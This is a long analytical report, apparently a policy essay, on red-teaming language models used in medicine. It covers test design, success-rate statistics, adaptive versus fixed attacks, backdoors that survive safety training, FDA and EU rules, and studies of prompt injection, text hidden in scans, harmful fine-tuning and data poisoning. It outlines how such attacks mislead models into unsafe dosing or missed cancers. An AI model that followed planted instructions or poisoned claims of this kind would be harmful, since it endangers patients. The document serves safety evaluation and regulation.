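Before running any tests, the testers define an unsafe output as a summary that omits a recorded allergy or lists a medicine at a dose that isn't in the letter. A vague definition such as "a harmful summary" would leave too much to argue about later.

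To build the attack set, the testers next write 40 realistic letters, each with a recorded allergy, and prepare ten pieces of hostile text that use different methods. They pair each letter with all ten, which makes 400 combinations.

They run each combination five times because language models generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. The effect can be large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small, older open model. When the model answered each request once, their strictest grader found no unsafe answers. When it answered each one 100 times, the grader found at least one unsafe answer for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the figure was closer to 42%.

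Someone must then grade the 2,000 summaries, which is fairly easy in this example because an allergy is either in the summary or missing. Grading free-form advice is much harder, and the result can depend on the choice of grader. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when a program counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English.

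A stricter method uses several graders. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, from different companies, agreed that the reply was harmful. For one attack on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the first automatic scorer had flagged. Franco also found that graders have to read the whole reply, because some replies open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content.

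The testers can then calculate the attack success rate. If 60 of the 2,000 summaries are unsafe, the rate is 3%. If those 60 are spread across 18 of the 40 letters, the attacks worked at least once on 45% of the letters. Both figures are correct, and a company could advertise the smaller one. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing rates that measure different things, and liken it to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

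Finally, the testers count over-refusals, cases in which the system declines something legitimate and safe. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The testers therefore run the system on 100 ordinary letters that contain genuine instructions, such as stopping a blood thinner before surgery. If a new filter blocks 12 of these letters because they look like prompt injections, the doctor loses important information. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, found that defences that suppressed fixed attacks often made the system substantially less useful.

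Refusals can also affect how comparisons between models should be interpreted. In Franco's test, an automated attack that tries many branching rewrites of a request succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Among only the prompts that each model answered, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%, so most of Fable 5's advantage came from declining more often. Declining was the right response because all the requests were harmful, but the attack success rate alone doesn't measure whether the model would be just as reluctant to help a worried patient.

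### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose testers make 100 independent attack attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 3%.

If no attack succeeds during testing, the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

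An attacker is also more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. If p is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If p is 3%, the chance is 95%. So a product could pass a 100-attempt test without a single failure and still very probably fail against an attacker who makes another 100 attempts.

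These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but neither assumption is quite true. The 1% average could arise because one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, in which case repeating a failed request achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can succeed more often than calculated. The 3% limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test.

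### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks written before the test. It is cheap, and testers can run the same list on every product and version. But developers can train their models against a published list, and real attackers aren't limited to it.

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response to the results. The attacker can be a person, or a program that generates candidate attacks, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and revises the best ones. Adaptive attacks succeed much more often than fixed ones, even against strong models. Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, and 0.17% succeeded, compared with 8.5% for adaptive search. The adaptive attacks that succeeded usually did so within the first one or two rounds of revision.

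Defences that look strong against fixed attacks often do badly against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, across several defences on one model, the highest attack success rate against each averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some defences do better. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports one that stopped 94% of fixed injection attacks and 87% of adaptive ones.

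The choice between a fixed attack set and adaptive testing resembles one that the FDA has already faced. Its reviewers have rejected automated vulnerability scans that makers submitted as penetration tests. A fixed attack set is much like such a scan, while adaptive testing is closer to a penetration test. Human testers also remain useful alongside automated ones. Nasr and colleagues found that, on a selection of defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

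### Patches and retraining

The analogy with penetration testing is weakest when the maker has to fix what the testers found. In the earlier pump example, the engineers knew why a restart let old commands through. After their fix, the pump will reject every replayed command unless somebody changes that part of the design.

A model's behaviour comes from a very large number of parameters acquired in training, so a weakness can seldom be traced to one faulty line of code. The weakness shows up in a fraction of attempts, perhaps 3%, rather than being simply present or absent. Developers can train the model on the attacks that worked, but this may protect it only against similar attacks. One such defence had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96% with an adaptive search. They also tested four filters designed to detect hostile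 text. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

Safety training may also fail to remove a backdoor, which is a weakness planted in a model. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which backdoors survived the main methods developers use to make models safe, including adversarial training. A hospital that downloads a compromised model and retrains it on its own cases can't assume that the backdoor is gone.

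Even a weakness that developers have reduced can return with the next version. The two types of attack that Franco ran against both models succeeded 2.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.2% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for the newer version, so the size of the increase is uncertain, though he considers the direction sound. Other results improved with the update, including the branching attack's success rate on requests that endangered children, which fell by nearly half. Conventional software updates can also bring back old bugs, but an engineer can usually repeat the test that exposed a bug and see definitively whether it has returned. After a model update, testers have to estimate the success rates again.

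The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Fresenius Kabi found that some security holes in infusion pumps needed new hardware. Makers can also limit the damage from a model weakness with ordinary engineering. Vassilev and colleagues describe designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. UpDoc's cap on dose changes works this way, whether or not the company had attackers in mind. If someone got the model to record a false glucose reading, the next dose could still be wrong, but the cap would limit the change. The cap is a fixed rule in conventional software, so a penetration tester can check it and the maker can patch it.

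## Whether existing rules already cover attacks on the model itself

The argument's third premise is that existing rules do not cover hostile input to a model. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) got several commercial language models to recommend dangerous drugs. They wrote that FDA and European regulations "lack adversarial-robustness requirements or mandatory red-team evaluation." Red teaming is an organised attempt by people or programs to make a model fail.

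Lee and colleagues cite no rule to support the claim. By the time they published it in December 2025, regulators and standards bodies on both sides of the Atlantic had already written about attacks on AI models. Whether any of those documents imposes a requirement depends on its wording, legal force and, in Europe, a timetable that the EU institutions began revising in 2025.

### The FDA's general cybersecurity guidance

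The February 2026 guidance covers device software in general, and its table of contents has no entry for AI. But several of the tests it recommends could include an attack on a model. Under vulnerability testing, the FDA lists "abuse or misuse cases", malformed and unexpected inputs, robustness, and fuzz testing. A penetration tester could reasonably treat the model as part of the product and try a prompt injection.

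Whether those words cover attacks on the model depends largely on how a maker reads them. Fuzz testing feeds software broken data, so it may miss a prompt injection, which is often ordinary English and leaves the software running normally. "Robustness" is a single word listed beside fuzz testing, which suggests the older software sense of coping with bad data. Misuse cases are the closest fit, because a jailbreak is a way of misusing a chatbot. But a maker who checked only that the login screen locks after ten wrong passwords could also claim to have tested for misuse.

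An FDA reviewer could therefore use this guidance to ask for tests that attack the model, but a maker could follow it in good faith without running any such tests.

### When the model changes

The guidance fits models worst when a maker updates one, because makers can submit less documentation for changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity. They supply the full documentation when a change may affect it, as with new encryption, new connections and new ways of delivering updates.

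The FDA gives three examples of changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity: a different material, a different sterilisation method, and an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity as they were. For these, the maker still supplies its plan for handling vulnerabilities and its list of software components. But it may replace the threat model and test reports with short descriptions of whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, and whether the maker has fixed any such vulnerabilities since the last authorisation.

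That is sensible for conventional software. If the maker of a heart monitor improves the formula that averages the pulse, an attacker usually gains no new way to attack the device.

Retraining a model is different because it can change the model's weaknesses without changing the system around it. Suppose the company that sells the referral-letter assistant retrains its model on another year of letters. The servers, connections and screens stay the same, so this looks like only an algorithm change. But the model's parameters are new, and hidden text that made the old version drop an allergy from 3% of summaries might now do so in 8%. The company can truthfully report that it knows of no critical vulnerability, because nobody has attacked the new version. Retraining is also when poisoned data would enter the model.

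Franco tested two successive Anthropic models and found that some attacks succeeded about three times as often against the newer one, which suggests that the worry is realistic. Lee and colleagues also warn that later updates may make the models they tested more or less vulnerable.

The clause leaves some room for judgment. The FDA introduces its examples with "in general" and "could include", and it intends to consider known security concerns whatever the type of change. A reviewer who understood language models could refuse the short form. The regular tests the FDA recommends after release might also catch a new weakness. Still, the default is wrong for language models, and the FDA could correct it by adding retrained and replaced models to the changes that may affect security.

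### The 2025 draft on AI devices

The FDA had described attacks on models more precisely a year earlier, in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Its cybersecurity section lists seven risks that an attacker could cause or exploit. They include data poisoning, model evasion (the FDA's name for attacks with adversarial examples) and model bias, which covers backdoors. The other four are stealing a model or inferring details from it, leakage of sensitive data, deliberate overfitting (fitting a model so closely to particular data that it performs poorly on other data) and performance drift.

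Prompt injection is not among the FDA's seven examples, although the agency says its list is incomplete. The examples apply more to a classifier that reads scans than to a chatbot that reads letters.

The FDA's draft also presents its recommendations on these attacks as a way to meet the legal obligations in section 524B for AI products that are cyber devices. If that reading is right, "reasonable assurance" that a device is secure already includes assurance about its model, and the statute covers more than Lee and colleagues suggested.

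The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that the FDA wants a marketing submission for an AI device to include a threat model that addresses AI-specific risks, results from fuzz and penetration tests, and a description of the controls that prevent data leakage. The defences listed in the article include adversarial training and checks on incoming data.

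The FDA has been slow to finalise the draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* places the final AI guidance on the B-list, which the agency's device centre will publish "as resources permit", rather than on its A-list of priorities. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, the centre's director, said that the FDA was still looking at comments on the draft, MedTech Dive reported. The fiscal year ended on 30 September, and on 22 October the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber still described the document as a draft whose proposals "are not current requirements".

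FDA reviewers are already asking about AI security, before the final text is out. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about the security of AI devices, including data poisoning and access to personal data. Some of these questions went to companies whose products have only a USB port. The firm gives no count, and it has an interest in companies taking the questions seriously because it advises them on such submissions. But its account agrees with the deficiency letters that Espinosa analysed, in which reviewers objected to threat models that omitted AI-specific threats.

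Makers who want a fuller list of attacks can use AAMI CR515:2025, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation on the security of machine-learning devices. It describes 15 types of threat, including poisoned data, crafted inputs, predictions altered as they leave the model, and compromised machine-learning libraries. It supplements the SW96 standard with advice on threat modelling and on defences for each stage of a model's life. The FDA has formally recognised CR515, which gives makers good reason to use it but doesn't require them to.

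### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA names prompt injection in its discussion paper on generative AI, issued on 18 August 2026. The paper has little authority. It neither states nor proposes what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt the approaches it discusses.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency wants the responses to "inform the development of future guidance". More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, published its article *GenAI*.

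Guidance on generative AI devices may take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through individual decisions, accepting predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. If generative AI follows the same course, reviewers' demands on the next few products may matter more than the new discussion paper.

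#### The risk grid

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each device function on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts. The least independent functions only give information, such as a patient's risk of a future heart attack. Functions at the next level direct an action, such as telling a patient to go to hospital. Those at the third level act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the highest level are fully autonomous. The second scale measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

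Innolitics reproduces several of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke.

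A maker can't lower the ranking of a directive answer by adding "talk to your doctor". The FDA is also considering higher rankings for products that patients use directly, because patients are less able to recognise a bad answer. The agency treats informing and directing as two ends of a continuum. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues.

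Neither scale measures how likely an error is. That suits deliberate attacks, and the FDA takes the same approach in its cybersecurity guidance. A wrong insulin dose is equally serious whether the model misinterpreted the patient's speech or followed a hidden instruction.

However, makers can't yet tell from the grid what they need to do. Covington points out that the FDA has not matched regions of the grid to the existing device classes or to particular levels of testing. The grid also doesn't help a company decide whether its product is a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks the FDA to refine them, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

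#### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA is considering a premarket evaluation modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. Benchmarking would come first, using many test cases and no patients. Clinical confirmation would follow and, depending on the risk, could range from running the device on old patient records to a prospective study.

Innolitics lists ten elements from which the FDA would choose according to a device's intended use and risk:

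| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Missed emergencies, false reassurance and needless alarm |
| S.2 Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Failures under hostile prompts, prompt injection or emotional pressure, drift in long conversations, and over-refusal |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
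| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Errors about guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients |
| E.2 Information gathering and analysis | Missing follow-up questions and conclusions reached too early |
| E.3 Quantitative and measurement analysis | Wrong doses, wrong unit conversions and acceptance of implausible values |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Unclear or coercive language, lack of empathy, and excessive trust by users |
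| R.1 Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Answers that change when testers repeat, reword or reorder the input |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Worse results for some dialects, accents, literacy levels or demographic groups |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors and irreversible actions without a human check |

The word "robustness" appears in R.1, but that element mostly concerns harmless variation. Deliberate attacks belong to S.2.

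To apply S.2 to an app that adjusts insulin within limits set by a doctor, one tester might play a frightened patient and beg for a dose above the maximum. Another might paste in a diet article with a hidden instruction to ignore the doctor's limits. A third might start with ordinary questions about insulin and, over 30 messages, move to asking the app to diagnose chest pain. The app should stay within its limits each time and, in the last case, direct the patient to urgent care.

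The testers also ask questions the app is meant to answer, such as whether a snack before bed affects tomorrow's dose. Refusing to answer these also counts as a failure. It is a safety problem too, because a patient who can't get an answer about insulin may guess.

Other principles in the paper address weaknesses of today's attack tests. The maker would set the methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, whether people or language models, would be independent of both the sponsor and the model's developer. Testing would cover "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model alone. That matters because an attacker can use any of the instructions, documents and connections the maker adds to the model.

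S.2 still leaves gaps. Its title refers to staying within scope, but some attacks succeed while the assistant does so. If hidden text in a letter makes the assistant omit an allergy from its summary, the assistant is still summarising the letter, as its maker intended. Prompt injection is on the S.2 list, so the FDA may mean to include such cases, but a sponsor could read the element more narrowly. Data poisoning and altered scans don't appear in Innolitics' account of the ten elements. Benchmarking at high volume also favours fixed lists of attacks, which find far fewer weaknesses than adaptive search.

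One option in the paper, benchmarking a modified device again on the same capabilities, could handle updates better than the algorithm-change clause. If S.2 were part of that repeat test, a retrained model would face new attacks even if its architecture had stayed the same. The FDA also asks how makers should detect changes that an outside developer makes to the underlying model. Other ideas in the paper include accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, and creating a confidential file on each foundation model that sponsors could cite.

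### The European Union's AI Act

Lee and colleagues' claim fits European legislation least well. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, had been in force for more than a year when they published. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the systems' makers must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause model errors, and attacks on confidentiality.

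AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, as is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The notified body would check the AI and device requirements in one procedure, so the device could not be sold unless its AI met Article 15(5).

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers to build systems that resist attack, but it doesn't prescribe an attack test. Article 9 comes closer, because it requires makers to test high-risk systems before release against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. Together, the two articles give a notified body good grounds to ask how often attacks succeed. However, Article 15 refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which might not cover jailbreaks, since a patient who persuades a chatbot to ignore its limits is an authorised user.

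None of this binds medical device makers yet. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on August 2028 as a fixed date.

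In December 2025 the Commission made another proposal, which would amend the device regulations to move them to a different section of the AI Act's annex. Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, though the Commission would have to take them into account when it wrote detailed rules under device law. Until it did so, makers would be subject to the Medical Device Regulation's general duty of information security and few requirements specific to models.

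#### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the explicit duty that Lee and colleagues found missing, but for different products. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

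These tests are meant to find systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health or safety, for example. The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which developers can use to show compliance, focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could test thoroughly for all four without checking whether a hidden instruction changes a patient's dose. Article 55 also applies only to the model, not to what a clinic or app company later builds around it.

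#### Standards and the United Kingdom

Standards will supply much of the practical content of Article 15. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for two that directly concern it: prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, and prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission formally cites such a standard, a product whose maker follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Until then, a notified body must decide for itself how much resistance to attack is enough.

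The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, under which developers should test the security of models and systems before release. The code covers AI in general.

### How much of the premise survives

Regulators had not overlooked attacks on models, so Lee and colleagues were wrong if they meant otherwise. They were closer to the truth about requirements, because no rule now in force in the United States, the European Union or Great Britain expressly requires a medical device maker to attack its AI model before sale.

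Someone could object that no express rule is necessary. Section 524B doesn't mention penetration tests either, yet reviewers in practice require them before connected devices can be sold. They could now require prompt injection tests under the same general duty, and the questions Hogan Lovells describes suggest they have started to.

This is a good objection, and it narrows the premise considerably for cyber devices. But it relies on each reviewer thinking to ask, and outsiders can't easily check whether anyone did. UpDoc's public files report cybersecurity testing but don't mention a language model, so they don't show whether anyone tried to mislead the one its maker describes. The objection also fails for chatbots outside device law, whose makers don't face an FDA reviewer.

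The premise therefore holds in a weaker form than Lee and colleagues gave it. Regulators have recognised the hazard, but they do not yet require a specific test for it in medical AI.

| Rule or document | What it covers | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Reasonable assurance that cyber devices are secure, with no mention of AI models | Yes | In effect since 29 March 2023 |
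| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Misuse cases, robustness, fuzz and penetration testing, with less paperwork for many algorithm changes | No | 3 February 2026 |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Data poisoning, evasion, backdoors and other attacks on models | No, still a draft in October 2026 | January 2025 |
| AAMI CR515 | 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices | No, but the FDA recognises it | 2025 |
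| FDA discussion paper | Ten benchmark elements, including prompt injection and over-refusal under S.2 | No, and not guidance | 18 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) (EU) | Resistance of high-risk systems to poisoning and hostile inputs | Yes, once it applies | For devices, 2 August 2027 in the 2024 text and 2 August 2028 in the 2026 deal |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Adversarial testing of the largest general-purpose models for systemic risks | Yes | Since 2 August 2025 |
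| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (UK) | Security testing of AI systems before release | No | January 2025 |

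## How often attacks on medical AI succeed and whether they could hurt patients

The argument's fourth premise is that attacks on medical AI work and could injure patients. Researchers have published many success rates, nearly all from simulations. The risk to patients is harder to estimate, because it depends on who would bother to attack, how they would get hostile text to the model and whether anyone would act on its output.

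### The 216 conversations

Lee and colleagues, who called for compulsory red teaming, wrote 12 clinical scenarios and picked a bad treatment for each. The treatments ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. The researchers tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

Each simulated conversation had six turns. In the third, the patient asked for treatment and a program added hidden text to the request. In some scenarios, the text used details of the patient's case to make a bad treatment look reasonable. For the most dangerous drugs, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines.

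The team ran each scenario three times per model with the attack and three times without. The attacked models recommended the bad treatment in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). For the 108 unattacked conversations, the paper reports four unsafe answers in one place and only one in another, both far below the attacked rate. Claude 3 Haiku was the only model that resisted the attack, in 6 of its 36 attacked conversations, including all three about thalidomide. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the model was still giving the bad advice on the last turn, after the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe.

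The paper's figures for each level of harm are less reliable. It lists four "high" harm scenarios and five "extremely high" ones, which should give 36 and 45 attacked conversations, but the results report 45 and 36. The mismatch doesn't affect the totals, but it casts doubt on the often-repeated figure of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios.

In October 2025 the team tried a refined attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It worked in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the 15 runs without the attack produced the recommendation.

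Five runs can show that an attack is possible but not how often it works. If the true success rate were 48%, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in 40, so the result doesn't rule out that rate by the usual 95% standard. Pooling the three models' results gives 14 successes in 15 runs, which puts the lower limit on the success rate at about 68%, but those runs cover only one attack in one scenario.

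### Scans, patient notes and training data

Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2019 that health care was a likely target for people trying to fool AI on purpose, because so much money depends on medical systems' conclusions. At the time, the worry was mostly about slightly altered images. Models that read both images and text are much simpler to attack, since an attacker can just write on the image.

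Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tried this with images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. They told the model to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction was in the text prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it. Over 594 attacks, the models missed far more cancers than they had without interference:

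| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the text was so faint or small that a doctor would probably overlook it. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, such text worked about as well as large, clear text, while the two Claude models were much less affected by faint text. Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content didn't solve the problem.

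Even without an attack (first column), the best model missed one in six lesions, although the researchers had chosen ones that looked highly suspicious. Hospitals should not have been relying on these models to find cancer even before they were attacked. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, a later experiment, included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hostile text cut its average accuracy on eight tasks from 80% to 45%, which is too low to be useful in an operating theatre. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 74% to 26%.

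Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave GPT-4 notes about real hospital patients along with malicious instructions. The share of answers that recommended a dangerous combination of drugs rose from 0.5% to 80.6%, and the share that recommended vaccination fell from 100% to 4%. An attacker who can write the model's instructions resembles a corrupt insider at an app company more than a stranger on the internet.

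The same team also fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on deliberately wrong answers. GPT-4 then recommended dangerous drug combinations 77% of the time without any malicious prompt. This kind of attack needed many bad examples. GPT-4o's scores on standard medical tests mostly held up after similar training, although the version trained to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 61% on one test, compared with 68% for its clean counterpart.

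Corrupting a model's original training data may take much less. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements but scored as well as clean models on the usual benchmarks. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is one million tokens, or fewer than 2,000 short articles. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that they generated 2,000 articles for $5 and that these increased harmful content by 4.8%.

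A 4.8% increase is small beside the other results here, and the experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers trained the models themselves, and the models had only 1.3 or 4 billion parameters. They also put the fake articles directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to post them online, and the attack would work only if a developer collected them and no filter removed them. The experiment shows only that a small amount of poisoned data can have a measurable effect once it is in the training set.

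### What a single false sentence does to newer models

Most of the attacks so far gave the model instructions. In 2026, several teams tried a less conspicuous method, inserting a false medical statement that looks like part of the case.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,932 medical questions, with plausible falsehoods written to go with the wrong answers. The researchers asked each model the plain question and, if it answered correctly, asked again with one false sentence added. Across 11 model configurations, the models abandoned the correct answer 51.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning did so 36.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning answered slightly more of the plain questions correctly than GPT-5.4, but abandoned the correct answer 65.0% of the time.

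How often a falsehood succeeded depended heavily on the source it was attributed to. Falsehoods presented as a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure succeeded 69.5% of the time. When the model was given a true statement supporting the right answer alongside false ones for all the wrong answers, the failure rate dropped to 18.7%, and to under 10% for the stronger commercial models.

In some of the failures, changing the answer may have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions, and for about one in six they were not satisfied that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence was added. The panel saw potential for serious harm in 38.2% of the cases it reviewed. If that proportion held for GPT-5.4's failures, a false sentence would lead to potentially serious harm in about one in seven of the questions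 the model had first answered correctly.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of falsehood on 8,627 of the same questions. One was a fabricated clinical claim, and the other was an assertion, with no reason given, that a particular wrong answer was right. GPT-5.4 chose the false answer 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the unsupported assertion.

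Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested two systems in which AI "specialists" discuss a case before deciding. Discussion sometimes helped a little against false information in the record and sometimes made things worse. The specialists tended to make the same mistake because they all read the same false passage. Without a defence, one inserted passage turned between 22% and 61% of correct answers into the attacker's chosen wrong one. In one example, a system first recommended preventive treatment for a newborn exposed to HIV, but offered reassurance instead after reading an inserted note that cited expert consensus.

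Existing defences mostly look for text containing instructions, so they can miss a persuasive clinical note that contains none. Even with the best existing defence against that attack, the expert-consensus note succeeded 31% of the time on one underlying model and 44% on the other. However, when Sakib and colleagues asked a model that had followed a false note to check it against the patient's symptoms and test results, the model rejected the note in 84% to 89% of cases. They built a defence around that separate check, which cut the success rate on exam questions to between 4% and 7% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The defence was less effective when the system wrote free-text recommendations, 12% to 20% of which were still harmful.

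Attacks on models work, including on models that companies were selling in 2026. Success rates vary too much to summarize in one number. A model is easy to mislead with one authoritative-looking false statement, but a good model is much harder to mislead if it is also given the correct information.

### Are the tests clinically realistic?

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies published up to September 2025 and judged that only 11 used scenarios that could plausibly arise in clinical work. A sceptic could use that figure to dismiss most of the evidence for compulsory testing.

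The figure means less than it seems to, because the reviewers asked whether a practising clinician could plausibly put the question to a model during routine work. Deliberate deception fails that test by definition. They classed 19 studies as implausible, 15 of them because the input was meant to mislead the model. Those 15 include Clusmann and colleagues' study and what appears to be an earlier version of Lee and colleagues'. By the same standard, every penetration test of an insulin pump would be implausible, because replaying radio commands is not part of a nurse's routine work.

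Chang and colleagues call adversarial tests essential for finding technical failures, but want them alongside tests with incomplete notes, ambiguous questions and honest mistakes. They object, fairly, that researchers have done too little of the second kind, so a hospital can't tell from this literature how a model will behave on an ordinary day. The review does not settle whether the attacks themselves are realistic, which depends on attackers rather than clinicians.

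### Four possible attackers

#### A user who jailbreaks their own adviser

Suppose a man with back pain wants to take more opioid tablets than his doctor prescribed. The chatbot refuses to help, so he asks again, saying he is writing a novel. If the trick works, he gets the help he wanted and is also the person in danger. The chatbot is the weak point because nothing else enforces the limit.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested 13 models whose weights anyone can download on *MPIB*, a benchmark of medical prompt injection. When the hostile instructions were in the user's own message, the rate of severely harmful answers ranged from 64.2% to 98.5%. The scoring exaggerates the danger, though it is unclear by how much. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers counted every grade they couldn't read as unsafe, which was 27% of the grades across the benchmark's attacks. The models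 were also fairly old. Franco's adaptive search, which used general harmful requests rather than medical ones, succeeded far less often against the much stronger Opus 4.8.

Patients who are sincerely mistaken seem less likely to lead a model to a wrong answer than users who deceive it, for example by pretending to quote a hospital protocol. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, a bare assertion of the wrong answer shifted GPT-5.4 towards that answer by 71 percentage points when the assertion appeared to come from an authority, but by only 4 when it came from the patient.

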